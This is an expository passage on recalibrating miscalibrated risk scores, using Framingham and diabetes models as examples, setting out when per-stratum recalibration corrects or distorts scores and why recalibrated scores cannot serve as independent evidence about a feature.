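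*Against reflexive recalibration* (2024) criticises researchers who adjust a miscalibrated score without considering what caused the error. One of its examples is the Framingham model of heart disease, developed on a mostly white population. One study found that it overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, and another that it underestimated risk for Indigenous Australians. Both studies replaced the model's average risk factors and incidence with local values, without discussing why the model had failed for these groups.

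Recalibrating can still make sense because the usual cause of miscalibration is well known. *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* argues that risk factors such as smoking multiply risk by similar amounts in different countries and periods, while the underlying rate of disease varies. In many such models, the predicted risk is 1 − S₀ʰ, where S₀ is the chance that an average person stays healthy and h is the ratio of a person's hazard to the average. If S₀ is 0.95, someone with twice the average hazard has a predicted risk of 9.8%. In a population where S₀ is actually 0.90, the same person's risk is 19%. Resetting S₀ corrects everyone's predicted risk without changing the effects of the risk factors.

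Recalibration has had mixed results. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* reports that a new intercept and slope corrected four models in every African and European cohort it studied. Fitting an intercept and slope guarantees this correction on the data used to fit them, so it needs to be tested on new data. In *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, recalibration improved a score for both sexes and all ethnic groups in one Singapore cohort, but the score was still miscalibrated for Chinese men and women and Malay women in a second cohort.

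Recalibration can also overshoot. *The ARIC predictive model reliably predicted risk of type II diabetes* (2012) tested a Framingham diabetes model on 1,401 people, 7.8% of whom developed the disease. The original model predicted 2.0% and the recalibrated one predicted 16.9%, which is further from the observed rate. In the same study, recalibrating another model, ARIC, improved its prediction from 9.8% to 8.5%.

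Whether a repair helps depends on the cause of the error.

| Why the score disagrees with the records | What recalibrating the stratum does |
|---|---|
| The outcome is more common there than in the training data | Corrects the scores |
| Doctors treat people with high scores, and the treatment works | Lowers the scores of people who need the treatment |
| The records miss more true outcomes there | Lowers the scores to match the incomplete records |
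| A measurement is faulty there | Corrects the average but leaves the ranking of patients damaged |

For the causes in the second and third rows, recalibration does harm even though it improves every calibration plot. For example, a hospital that lowered its scores because treated patients had survived might stop treating similar patients. These two causes are worth ruling out before any repair. When neither applies, a hospital can recalibrate at once and keep looking for the cause, because waiting for a full explanation leaves doctors using risks known to be wrong. The hospital still needs to know the cause to judge how long the repair will last.

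### What repair does to a feature comparison

Recalibrating each stratum separately improves the scores for decisions, but they can no longer serve as independent evidence about the feature. By the score equation, a recalibration map with its own intercept for a stratum makes that stratum's mean score equal its observed outcome rate in the data used for the fit. For the 2,000 queries, separate recalibration changes the predicted difference between Present and Absent from 0.17 to the observed 0.142. The fit forces this match, so the match doesn't confirm the observed difference.

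Even a meaningless feature passes such a check. If someone labelled a random half of the 2,000 queries "Present", the outcome rates of the two halves would still differ by about 0.016 on average. Fitting a separate map to each half would build that difference into the scores, and calibration in both halves would look excellent. Multicalibration has the same effect, up to its tolerance, whenever the feature defines one of its groups. So does any regression that includes the feature as a predictor, like the one in the hallucination study.

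If the repair copied a chance difference in outcome rates into the scores, that difference shouldn't recur in new cases. If it does recur, that shows only that the outcome rates differed in both samples, which the analyst could have learned without any scores. To use a score as separate evidence, the analyst has to compare the strata on their scores from before the repair, and those scores must come from a model whose training and recalibration used none of the outcomes under study.
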